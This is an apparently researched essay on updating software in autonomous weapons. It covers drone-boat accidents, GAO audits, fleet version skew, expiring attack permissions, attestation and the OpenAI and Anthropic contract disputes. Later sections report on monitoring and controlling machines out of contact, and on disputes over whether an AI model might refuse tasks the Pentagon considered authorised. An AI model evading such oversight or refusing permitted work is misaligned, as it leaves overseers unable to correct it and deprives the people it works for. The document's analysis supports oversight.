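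The published explanation for both accidents rests on one unnamed person with direct knowledge, who told Reuters that a combination of software failures and human error had caused them, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate autonomy software. The source didn't mention an update, so it is unclear whether somebody had recently changed the software or the fault had been there all along. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment, and the Pentagon didn't answer questions about the cause. After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, according to two people familiar with the matter, but that doesn't prove L3Harris's software was to blame. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

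Because the cause isn't public, it's hard to say which check would have prevented the collision. One useful test would be to stop a boat without warning in front of another. It would help to repeat it after every change to either company's software, because two programs that each work alone can still fail when they exchange messages. For example, if BlackSea changed how its boat reports a stalled engine, another company's autonomy software might keep treating the boat as moving.

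#### Boats that stopped responding

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported failures of systems from Anduril, which also supplied software for the boats. OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* collects coverage of that report. Uncrewed boats running Anduril's Lattice software stopped responding to commands during a Navy exercise and became a hazard to other vessels. Navy personnel warned of extreme risk and possible loss of life if nobody corrected the problems.

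The AI-written summaries in the OECD's database differ on whether some of the failures caused harm or only a risk of it. They support the claim that the boats stopped and that the Navy received a serious warning, but they don't identify the faulty part of the software or mention a recent change to it.

#### The companies' defence

Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of development. The Pentagon similarly defended its boat tests as a "competitive and iterative approach, between operators and industry."

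Engineers learn very little from a test that can't fail. It is much better for an uncrewed boat to hit another uncrewed boat off California than to hit a crewed ship in a war. According to Manson's book, the people running Replicator weren't yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel, so they were leaving the most dangerous step for later. If journalists and officials treat every crash as a scandal, companies may run easier tests.

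The argument is much weaker when tests put people at risk. The towboat captain was in the water because the test put a crewed vessel next to a machine that nobody on board could stop. A warning about loss of life suggests that some of the sailors thought the tests were unsafe, regardless of what the company might learn from them.

A failed test makes the next version safer only if engineers find the cause and test the correction, which can take hundreds of runs without a failure. Replicator's deadline was less than two months away when the towboat capsized. This defence of failed tests also doesn't apply to failures after delivery. The OECD summaries report that Ukrainian forces stopped using some of Anduril's drones because they crashed often and were vulnerable to jamming.

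### Why accident reports can't give a failure rate

An accident report can prove that a particular failure is possible. The Seville accident showed that one software installation can disable three engines. To calculate how often such failures happen, an analyst would also need to know how many installations went well and how many left an unnoticed fault.

The Patriot shows how many failures can go unnoticed. Any battery running the same software for more than 20 hours would have lost track of a Scud, but people found out only if a Scud came. The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict. The Dhahran failure can't be used to estimate how often these changes were dangerous, because nobody has published a similar study of the others, some of which may have saved lives.

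Secrecy makes the public count even less informative. Suppose armed forces send out 10,000 updates. If one causes an accident that becomes public, the public count is one. If 50 cause accidents and only 2% of those become public, the count would also be one on average, though the true rate is 50 times higher.

| Case | Time until a detailed public account | Who provided it |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Less than three weeks | The company |
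| Patriot | About a year | Auditors working for Congress |
| A400M | About two and a half years | A reporter who saw extracts from a confidential report |
| Capsized towboat | About nine months | The author of a book |
| Collision of two drone boats | About a month, without an official cause | Reporters with videos and unnamed sources |

Armed forces sometimes have a good reason to keep a fault secret. If the Army had announced in February 1991 that Patriots lost track of Scuds after 20 hours, Iraq could have used the information. That reason is weaker once every battery has the correction, and GAO published the details within a year. It hardly applies to the A400M, since an enemy gains little from knowing that a factory installation once erased some engine data. Airbus nevertheless declined to discuss the findings in detail because they weren't public, and Spain's defence ministry, the European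 regulator and Europrop declined to comment.

Secrecy also stops other programmes from learning about a fault that they may share. After the towboat capsized, rival companies agreed to exchange safety lessons, which helps them but not a drone maker outside the group with the same kind of remote lock. There seems to be no public report of a death caused by an over-the-air update to an autonomous weapon. There may have been no such death, the investigators' report may be classified, or an attack on the wrong vehicle may have been recorded as a success.

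## What auditors and reporters found in working programmes

Accident investigators start with a failure, so a programme that skips a check without having an accident never appears in their reports. Auditors and reporters can examine such programmes too, but they depend on programme records and on what officials will tell them.

### Ten AI projects at the Pentagon

*Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon applies its own guidance on responsible AI. (GAO, which also investigated the Patriot failure, took its current name in 2004.) The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, each about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the five armed services, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. The projects ranged from automatic target recognition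 to AI agents. Three involved weapons for target recognition or for seeing through camouflage, according to a caption that WXXI News ran with an NPR story on the report, so the sample includes projects similar to the drone retrained to see through netting.

GAO compared the projects with six tenets from the Pentagon's 2021 memo. The topics they cover include oversight, verification, monitoring and staff training. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the memo is "not a department instruction" but that the department had signalled that people should follow it.

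The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the fullest account of the answers.

| Subject | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Will someone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 don't know |
| Do the project's requirements match the responsible-AI tenets? | 4 said that none did |
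| Steps to apply the tenet on governance | All 10 had taken at least one |
| Oversight bodies set up in guidance, or begun | 9 |
| Steps to set up oversight activities | 7 |

The six projects with known risks in the first row aren't necessarily worse than the four without, because every weapon that picks out targets carries some risk in use, and an office can't reduce a risk it hasn't identified. The four that answered "no" may have looked and found none, or may not have looked yet. Czyz said some of the projects were at an early stage, which would excuse a "no" in 2025 but not once a weapon is ready for release.

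The third row means that the people who check those four projects against their requirements won't check whether the projects follow the memo. That doesn't prove the four were unsafe, since a project could ignore the memo and still test thoroughly under the ordinary weapons rules.

The "don't know" answers matter most for updates, because someone has to notice that a model has started missing vehicles before it can be retrained, and then monitor the retrained model to see whether it got worse at something else. "Don't know" is also the most believable answer in the survey, since an official gains nothing by pretending not to know. The seven who said "yes" were mostly describing an intention, and the survey couldn't test whether they would carry it out with a tight budget or a broken data link.

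#### What ten answers can support

GAO warns that its sample of ten AI projects can't show how common its findings are across the department. The department had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher, so the sample covers at most 2.6% of them. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

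If a spokesman says that every military AI project has a plan for monitoring after deployment, the three officials' answers are still enough to show that staff could not confirm this for every project in 2025. The published totals don't show how the problems overlap, so the four projects without matching requirements and the three with uncertain monitoring could be as few as four projects or as many as seven.

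In written answers, the Marine Corps reported that tools for responsible AI weren't available on classified systems, where much targeting data has to stay. The Air Force reported that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A service may therefore receive a new version of a model without being able to find out what the company trained it on, and would then have to rely almost entirely on its own tests.

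#### The office that should help them

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has a Responsible AI Division to help projects with such problems. The department authorised ten positions for the division in 2023, and three were filled as of February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office reorganised. Of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

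A working council where the services can share information did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components said they had problems during those months that other members might have helped solve. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, one difficulty was that offices interpreted the guidance differently.

GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The Pentagon agreed by email, but had done neither by 22 October. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) also found that the Pentagon, like some other agencies, doesn't systematically collect lessons from buying AI. If one service learns that a supplier's model gets worse over time, another may buy the same model without hearing about it.

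Hegseth has argued against slowing down for this sort of work, saying in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". GAO presents responsible AI as a way to speed adoption, because soldiers are quicker to use a system they trust, and it doesn't ask for a slower programme. Responsible AI may speed adoption over a system's whole life, but an extra test still delays an update that a unit is waiting for.

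### The F-35 and the six-month release

The F-35 fighter has the longest public record of any attempt to update a combat aircraft's software frequently. It has a pilot, and technicians install its software on the ground, so it is not an autonomous edge asset. But the programme promised regular releases, and outside officials reported for years on whether those releases arrived and worked.

In 2018 the programme adopted a plan to deliver improvements in small steps, with a new software release about every six months. Small changes are easier to test than large ones, and pilots wouldn't have to wait years for a correction.

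The Pentagon's operational test office reported in January 2020 that the process had fallen behind schedule. Changes meant to add a capability or fix a fault often made the software less stable or harmed some other function. Regression tests are meant to catch such failures, which occurred here in ordinary code, without any retrained model. The aircraft then had 873 open deficiencies, 13 of them in the most serious category. A year later it had 871, with 10 in that category. Engineers fixed many faults in between, but testers found almost as many new ones.

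GAO found in 2021 that testers were also discovering faults late, with nearly a quarter of the software defects found only after the software had gone to the test aircraft. A defect found in a laboratory may take an afternoon to fix. If a test pilot finds it instead, the programme has to diagnose it from flight data, build another version, fly again and often postpone the other tests planned for that flight.

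The programme responded by moving from six-month releases towards yearly ones, which gave testers more time. In doing so, it acknowledged that it had mostly not kept to the six-month schedule.

#### New computers and aircraft without combat software

The next large upgrade, Technology Refresh 3, gave the F-35 a faster processor, more memory and a new cockpit display. The software for it wasn't ready when the first aircraft came off the production line, so the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s in July 2023. In 2024 GAO reported that test pilots had to restart the radar and electronic-warfare systems mid-flight.

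Deliveries resumed in July 2024 with a reduced version of the software, which was good enough for training but not for combat. The Pentagon withheld part of the payment for each aircraft. This is a defensible way to release unfinished software, because the government openly restricted what pilots could do with it, and a safety case for training flights doesn't need to show that the weapons work. It would become dangerous if commanders forgot the restriction in a crisis.

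GAO reported in September 2025 that Lockheed Martin had delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all of them late, by an average of 238 days, compared with 61 days the year before. The wider modernisation effort, called Block 4, was more than $6 billion over its original cost and at least five years behind. The programme responded by shrinking Block 4 and postponing the parts that weren't ready. The test office had reported early in 2025 that the programme showed no improvement in meeting its software schedules. It expected dedicated operational tests of the new configuration no earlier than the middle of fiscal year 2026, roughly two years after deliveries resumed.

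Some of the F-35's problems have little to do with the pace of updates. It is an enormous system with many suppliers, and new computers would have caused trouble on any schedule. A small drone with a separate recognition model should be far easier to change. But comparing the number of known faults can mislead. The F-35 has hundreds of listed deficiencies partly because a large organisation spent years looking for them. A cheap drone may have only three known faults because it is simpler, or because nobody has looked very hard.

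### Half the staff at the test office

Much of the public record on the F-35 comes from the small office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the post in 1983 so that somebody outside the services would judge whether their weapons worked in realistic conditions. The services run the trials, but the Director's staff approve the test plans for major programmes, observe the tests and report to the Secretary and to Congress. Under Directive 3000.09, the Director also has a say in how much new testing an updated autonomous weapon gets.

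In late May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, from 94 to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. He wrote in a memorandum that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

There is a reasonable case for some reduction in staff, because the services have their own test organisations and a second group that asks for the same data in a different format can waste weeks. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, objected that the remaining staff might be too few to oversee critical programmes.

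The cut reduced the office's capacity to check whether a trial was realistic and whether its results supported the conclusion. The duties to test remained, and the services, which conduct the trials, could continue the flights. Suppose the office oversees 200 programmes and each releases an update every week. That would be 10,400 releases a year, or about 226 for each of its 46 staff. The previous staff of 94 would have had about 111 each, so no plausible level of staffing would let the office examine every release. It would have to judge each programme's method of testing and then sample the results, which takes people who understand machine learning and statistics.

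No one seems to have publicly measured how the cut has affected testing. Doing so would be hard, because outsiders normally learn from the office's own reports that a trial was too small or that a defect remained open. A drop in critical findings next year could be due to better weapons or to having fewer people available to find faults.

### Ukraine's case for speed

The best argument against long tests comes from Ukraine, where Russian forces can change their jamming or decoys within days. Suppose a unit flies 30 attack drones a day and 70% of them hit their targets, until a new form of jamming cuts that to 20%. The unit now hits 6 targets a day instead of 21. It would lose 30 hits if it spent two days testing a fix and 450 if it spent a month, and some of the tanks and guns that survived would kill Ukrainian soldiers.

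Drone makers and front-line units have adapted by working together directly. Crews commonly send engineers video and descriptions of faults through messaging apps, and many brigades have workshops that modify drones before use.

1. A crew loses several drones in the same place and sends the recordings to the maker.
2. An engineer works out what has changed, such as the frequency of the jamming.
3. The maker alters the software and tries it on a bench or over a field.
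4. A trusted crew flies the new version, often on a real mission.
5. If the crew likes it, other units get it too.

Ground robots are starting to follow the same pattern. Developments Today's *Software is becoming part of the weapon system* reports that the Ukrainian company DevDroid sends remote updates to ground combat robots. However, the article is based on a short summary of another report and gives no details of testing or faults.

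In this arrangement the crew is both the user and the final tester. This helps because no test range can reproduce the jamming on a particular stretch of front, and the crew has every reason to complain if a drone turns back towards its own trench. But the crew has less reason, and often no means, to check whether the burning vehicle in the last frame of video was the right one. A crew that likes the new version also does not have to persuade an independent person. Public descriptions of the practice cover how fast a change reaches the front in much more detail than who has the authority to stop it.

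#### What fast feedback can detect

A dozen flights with each version would normally reveal a fall in the success rate from 70% to 20%, but a smaller loss is far harder to detect. If an update lowers the rate from 20% to 15%, the unit loses a quarter of its hits. The unit would need about 900 flights with each version for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At 30 flights a day, testing the new version alone would take a month, and the maker will probably have replaced it by then.

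Rare software faults are even harder to identify. Drones at the front often fail because of jamming, weather, bad batteries and enemy fire, and a crash caused by a software error looks much like any other. The wreck usually stays where it fell, along with any data on board. This may be why detailed public accounts of harm from a bad Ukrainian update are so hard to find, and their scarcity is poor evidence that the updates are safe.

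Ukraine's experience therefore best supports fast updates when the old version has clearly stopped working and crews can see the fault. It offers less support for fast changes to how a machine chooses targets. In most Ukrainian attack drones, a pilot still picks the target and can reject a bad suggestion from the software. Many of these drones also fly over areas that civilians have largely left. An American drone that attacks on its own in a town would have neither protection.

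### The plan to let exercises and combat decide

Hegseth cited the war in Ukraine when he announced a new four-star Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to Military Times. A one-year effort, Project Agincourt, is meant to prepare the command. Its leaders are Owen West, who took leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who has led the development of uncrewed systems.

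The project puts soldiers, engineers and companies together in short development cycles, and moves money and decisions closer to the front. It will use realistic exercises and, when possible, combat to identify which systems deserve rapid expansion. In a letter of 19 October quoted by MeriTalk, West and Strasiser wrote, "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." They also promised that nobody would declare a system "ready on paper". The letter gives no date for the start of operational testing.

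The command's legal basis is still unsettled. According to the National Law Review, the president can create a combatant command himself and notify Congress within 60 days, but the special powers over budgets and purchasing may need legislation. Vincent, however, reports that a new command of this kind needs authorization in law. In a memo of 30 November, West and Strasiser set deadlines of 31 December for consulting Congress about the proposed powers and 7 January 2027 for sending the president a nominee for commander. They add that the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

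#### Who would do the testing

The National Law Review expects the Pentagon's new office for uncrewed systems to handle development and the tests that go with it. A joint task force for autonomous warfare would handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority to conduct operational tests.

Military services often test their own weapons, but they normally keep their operational testers separate from the people who want the weapon in use. If one task force has to deploy drones quickly and also decide whether they are ready, its testers will be under pressure from their own commander. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation could provide an outside check, but that office now has half its former staff.

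#### Why a good combat record can hide a defect

A strong argument for the plan is that combat supplies conditions that every other test can only approximate. Contractors hold demonstrations under conditions that suit them, and even a good test range has no enemy trying to win. A system that looks excellent on paper but fails in its first week of jamming should lose its funding, and American procurement officials have often been slow to cut it.

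But some things are much easier to measure in combat than others. Suppose two drones each fly 200 missions, and a strike on the wrong vehicle is logged as a success because nobody can inspect the wreck.

| | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct targets hit | 140 | 138 |
| Wrong vehicles hit | 2 | 12 |
| Successes in the log | 142 | 150 |
| Wrong vehicles hit if the drone goes on to fly 10,000 missions | 100 | 600 |

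Drone B hits fewer real targets than drone A and six times as many wrong ones, yet it wins the contract because the defect itself improves its record. More missions would only make its misleading lead more certain. The Pentagon would need people or other sensors to check a sample of the strikes independently before it decides which drone to buy in bulk.

Finding a defect on real missions can harm people even when someone recognises every mistake. If a fault causes a wrong strike on 1 mission in 100, it takes about 300 missions to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once, and those missions will include three wrong strikes on average. On a range, the same three errors would hit empty vehicles. The Navy's boat tests in 2025 showed that exercises can endanger people too, but whoever runs an exercise can clear the area and stop it.

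Updates weaken the comparison further, because a programme can't count the old version's record towards the new one. After a three-month deployment with weekly releases, the log would cover about a dozen versions of each drone, and the version the Pentagon then orders by the thousand may have flown for only the last few days.

The public statements describe how a system qualifies for expansion, but not what safety requirements it must meet before its first mission and after each change to its software. Supporters could answer that the plan puts exercises before combat, and that the existing rules on testing autonomous weapons still apply. If so, a drone would have to pass its safety tests first, and its combat record would determine only whether more are worth buying. That would be a good use of combat evidence, but the public statements don't confirm that this is the plan.

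## What overseers can see and correct when machines are out of contact

Once an update is in use, overseers need to know which version each machine is running, find out what the machine did, and be able to stop or correct it. All of this depends on contact, which a machine in the field may not have for hours or weeks, making it harder to monitor than most software. Some officials in GAO's survey couldn't confirm that anyone would monitor their software in use.

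| Obstacle | Which version is running | What the machine did | Stopping or correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | The last report may be weeks old | Logs stay on board | Orders and updates may not arrive |
| Radio silence | The unit holds back reports, because a transmission reveals its position | Logs stay on board | Orders may arrive, but nobody gets a confirmation |
| Low bandwidth | A version number gets through | Video mostly doesn't | A stop order gets through quickly, a new model slowly |
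| Classification | The maker's engineers may not learn where a version is in use | Engineers without clearance can't see the recordings | They may have to fix a fault from a description |
| Destruction of the machine | Only the last report remains | The log is usually lost | Other machines with the same fault carry on |

Suppose a boat records 18 gigabytes of video on an eight-hour patrol, at 5 megabits a second, and its satellite link carries 100 kilobits a second. Sending the video would take nearly 17 days of continuous transmission. A new 25-megabyte recognition model would take a little over half an hour to send, and a version number would take a fraction of a second. Overseers could therefore know which software is installed but still know very little about how it behaves.

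### Version skew in a fleet of 500 boats

Suppose a navy releases an update to 500 uncrewed boats, and each boat has a 10% chance of making contact on any day, independently of the other boats and of earlier days. The expected number still running the old software after *n* days is

500 × 0.9ⁿ

| Days since release | Share on the old software | Boats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 450 |
| 10 | 35% | 174 |
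| 30 | 4% | 21 |
| 60 | 0.2% | 1 |

On average, the last boat gets the update after about 65 days.

In real fleets, more boats would probably go a long time without the update, because some work in places with much worse contact. If 400 boats have a 12.25% daily chance of contact and the other 100 have only 1%, the fleet's average is still 10%, but about 82 boats would still be running the old software after 30 days. Those boats may be the ones that face the heaviest jamming and so most need an update against it.

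The 10% figure is an assumption, because no armed force seems to publish how often its uncrewed boats or drones make contact, how many run outdated software, or how many never return a log. Public evidence on disconnected fleets comes mostly from single accidents and company demonstrations, which don't provide rates.

#### An urgent recall

Suppose all 500 boats have a defect that causes one wrong attack in every 1,000 boat-days, and the navy orders them to stop. The order travels over the same links as any update and takes ten days on average to reach a boat, so the fleet will run the faulty software for about 5,000 more boat-days and make about five more wrong attacks. If every boat stopped within a day, the expected number of further wrong attacks would be at most 0.5.

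The navy can shorten the delay by separating the stop order from the correction. An order of a few bytes can get through during a brief gap in the jamming, or over a long-range radio channel too slow to carry a new model. Slow contact also has one advantage, because a faulty update spreads slowly too. If engineers notice the fault three days after release, only about 135 boats will have installed the update.

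#### A staged release

Staged release depends on reports from the first wave, so each boat in that wave has to make contact twice, once to fetch the update and once to report how it went. After two weeks, only about four in ten boats would have done both. Those boats would tend to have the best links and would probably have faced the least jamming.

Silence also doesn't reliably show that a machine has been lost. Suppose 100 boats install an update that soon sinks five of them. Ten days later, about 38 boats will have sent nothing since the installation, compared with about 35 if the update were harmless. Chance alone often moves that number by five or more. The operators would have to wait about a month before wrecks probably made up most of the boats that had still sent nothing.

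#### Boats that work together

If a commander picks six boats at random ten days after the release, the chance that all six run the same version is about 8%. The chance would be higher for boats that sail together, since they often make contact together, but a commander shouldn't assume their versions match.

Mixing software versions can cause problems even if each version works well alone. Suppose version 12 adds a label for ambulances and sends it to other boats as code 7. Version 11 has no code 7, so a boat running it might discard the message or treat the object as an unknown vehicle. Engineers can limit the group to messages that its oldest version supports, but then the group loses the ambulance label. They can also prevent boats from attacking jointly unless their versions match, which on these figures would rule out most randomly chosen groups.

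Weekly releases make this worse. Just before each new release, about 261 of the 500 boats would have the latest version, 125 would be one version behind, 60 two behind, and the rest three or more. Testing the latest version only with the previous one would leave out nearly a quarter of the fleet.

### What logs omit, and what proof of version proves

A log entry might record that the boat classified an object as a patrol vessel with a score of 0.91 and fired. It may omit the image, the second most likely label and what the operator's screen showed. A log of detections also leaves out every object the model failed to detect. To check whether the model missed an ambulance, investigators would need the raw recording, which the boat may have overwritten to save space.

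One-way attack drones are especially hard to audit because the strike an investigator most wants to examine destroys the log. A drone could send a last still picture before impact, but a 100-kilobyte picture would take eight seconds to send on the slow link above, at the moment when jamming is likely to be strongest. The recovered logs are a biased sample because they come from machines that survived.

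An investigator also needs to know which model, settings and build produced a log entry, and ideally should be able to run the recording through that exact build again. To allow this, a programme that releases every week would have to archive about 52 builds a year and keep a working example of each type of chip.

Remote attestation, a method from computer security, can show overseers what a machine has loaded.

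1. When the boat starts, a security chip records a fingerprint of each piece of software before it runs.
2. Overseers send the boat a random number, so that an attacker can't answer with a recording of an earlier reply.
3. The chip signs the fingerprints and the number with a key that never leaves it.
4. Overseers check the signature and compare the fingerprints with those of the approved release.

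A fingerprint is better evidence than a version number, because two converted builds can share a number and still label the same vehicle differently. But the check usually covers only what the boat loaded at startup. If somebody later lowers the confidence score at which the boat reports a target, the fingerprint may not change unless the designers included the settings in it. Overseers also have no fingerprint more recent than the last contact.

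### Permissions that expire

Overseers can't order a machine to stop while it is out of contact, but they can set it beforehand to stop attacking when its permission expires. A boat, for example, carries a signed permission to attack using a particular software version, in a particular area, until a particular time. Overseers renew the permission at each contact, and they can recall a version by not renewing it.

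For more than a century, the law of war has required some weapons to become harmless after a set time. The Hague Convention on submarine mines of 1907 forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. A 1996 protocol on landmines requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allows no more than one in 1,000 to still work after 120 days. These treaties show that states can agree on an expiry time and a permitted failure rate for weapons nobody can call back, although neither was written for software.

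The difficulty is choosing how long a machine can be out of contact before its permission expires. For the 500 boats above, such a limit would work out as follows.

| Permission lasts | Working boats unable to attack at any given time | Longest a recalled version could go on attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 365 | 3 days |
| 7 days | 239 | 7 days |
| 14 days | 114 | 14 days |
| 30 days | 21 | 30 days |

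A navy with links this poor can't have both a quick recall and a fleet that is ready to fight. Better links or local renewal would help with both. In local renewal, a nearby crew with the right key renews the permission by cable or short-range radio. This restores contact with a responsible person, but the crew may not have heard about the recall.

Expiry also needs a clock that an enemy can't turn back. A boat that takes the time from GPS might accept a false signal that keeps the date from advancing, so it also needs its own counter that only runs forward.

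Directive 3000.09 requires confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent with the commander's intentions, and that it will otherwise end the engagement or ask an operator. A 40-minute battery largely limits a drone's time and range, and the next update can wait until it lands, but a boat on a six-week patrol needs explicit limits. Tight limits reduce the number of people the boat can encounter while its model is wrong, but they don't make the model more accurate.

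Another response is to keep the last known safe version of the software on board, but the enemy's decoys may have changed since people tested it, and the other boats in the group may no longer be able to exchange messages with a boat running it. Overseers therefore have to update the choice of fallback too, which they can do only while in contact with the boat.

### When the safe default is itself dangerous

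Designers commonly program a drone to return home when it loses its link. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test in Maryland and flew into restricted airspace near Washington. Operators later regained control, and the Navy blamed a software problem that had kept the helicopter from following its return procedure. A year earlier, operators had lost control of an American Reaper drone over Afghanistan, and a US fighter shot it down after it headed for the border. The return procedure is itself software, so programmes should repeat the lost-link test after each update.

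A default that works perfectly can also help an enemy, because anyone with a jammer can trigger it.

| Default after losing the link | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Return home | An enemy follows the drone to its crew, or sends a whole fleet home before an attack |
| Stop and wait | A boat drifts into a shipping lane, or the enemy captures it with its software |
| Land at once | The drone comes down among people |
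| Destroy itself | The explosion harms people nearby, and the log is lost |
| Hold fire | A defensive weapon leaves the crew it protects exposed |
| Continue the mission | Nobody can cancel an attack that has become unlawful |

In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170 spy drone. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed its communications link and then fed it false GPS signals, so that it landed in Iran while trying to return to its base. American officials instead blamed a malfunction, and the public evidence doesn't settle which account is correct. In 2012 a University of Texas team used false GPS signals to take control of a small civilian helicopter drone, but encrypted military signals are much harder to imitate.

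Weapons should not simply carry on when they lose contact. Designers can withdraw some permissions and leave others in place. A boat that has heard nothing for an hour might lose permission to start new attacks but keep its ability to steer, avoid collisions and jam incoming missiles. It might wait at one of several places that operators chose before the mission, because returning to base could lead an enemy there. A short delay before these changes take effect would stop an enemy from triggering them with a few seconds of jamming.

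A gun that defends a crewed ship is the hardest case. If it stops when its permission expires, an enemy can jam the link, wait for the gun to stop, and attack. If it keeps firing, it may be using a version that overseers have recalled for mistaking airliners for missiles, and it could kill hundreds of people. The ship's captain can decide whether to keep it running, but only if the captain has heard about the fault. On an uncrewed ship, the designers would have to make that decision months in advance.

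### The developer's view of its cloud and of a weapon

A company that runs a model in its own cloud can record requests, add filters and replace the model for every user at once. If the company gives the customer a copy instead, it may see nothing of how that copy is used. If the copy is on a weapon out of contact, even the customer sees nothing until the weapon can transmit its data or a team recovers it.

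OpenAI relied on this difference when it agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February and updated on 2 March, says the deployment is cloud-only and excludes edge devices because models on them might power autonomous lethal weapons. OpenAI says that in its own cloud it can check that nobody crosses its limits, and can run and update classifiers, programs that flag forbidden uses. Staff with security clearances are also involved.

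The exclusion is stricter than the contract language that OpenAI quotes, which bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't necessarily mean that a person approves each target. A lawyer could therefore argue that the contract language permits the system to direct an autonomous weapon that has passed its reviews. Keeping the model off the weapon avoids that argument for any machine that has to work without a communications link.

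OpenAI goes further and says that fully autonomous weapons would *require* edge deployment. That holds for a drone under jamming, but a drone with a good link could send pictures to a model in a data centre and attack whatever the model picked. No person would have selected the target, so the weapon would be autonomous under the directive. OpenAI would have to detect this use from the requests, and a question about which of six vehicles is armoured looks much the same whether an analyst or a drone sends it.

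It is unclear whether the exclusion of edge devices still holds. OpenAI's national security principles of 8 July 2026 still bar the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but the article doesn't mention edge devices. No later public statement seems to confirm or withdraw their exclusion. TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* reports that OpenAI has since expanded the agreement and that large parts of the contract are redacted.

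Outsiders have already had trouble establishing what the contract contains. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the Pentagon sought models with "minimal refusal rates" in papers from a freedom-of-information lawsuit. OpenAI told reporters that this was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. According to TechRadar, a Pentagon lawyer confirmed the document and then withdrew the confirmation.

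### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic supplied a version of its Claude models for national security work and relied on a contract to forbid two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't enforce those limits technically or see directly how the department used the model. Anthropic might never have found out if a contractor had put Claude on a strike drone.

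In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February 2026. On that day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk.

Anthropic's main argument about weapons was that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. It also argued that, as the developer, it knew the model's failures best. It said that military decisions belong to the department, and it offered to help move the work to another supplier.

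The department answered that the law already limits what it may do, and that no supplier should have a veto over operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war. He also said the company had suggested that the department call in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but a unit can't make that call while its communications are jammed.

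The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sided with Anthropic on 27 August about how deployed copies work. The company can't access, change or shut down a model once the department has it. The copy doesn't change by itself. Updating it means replacing it completely with a new version, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court ruled that punishing Anthropic was unlawful retaliation for criticism, and that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

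The Pentagon's worry has more force for the next version of the model, because a supplier that can't alter the current copy can still train new restrictions into its replacement. At a May hearing in a separate case, Judge Gregory Katsas said it made little difference whether the court considered the current model or the one the department would need three months later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). At the same hearing, Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice.

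In the latest ruling, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one, with Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised, and that the legal test depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The California case concerned a different statute, so both rulings can stand. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using it.

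On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). As of early December, the court doesn't seem to have decided.

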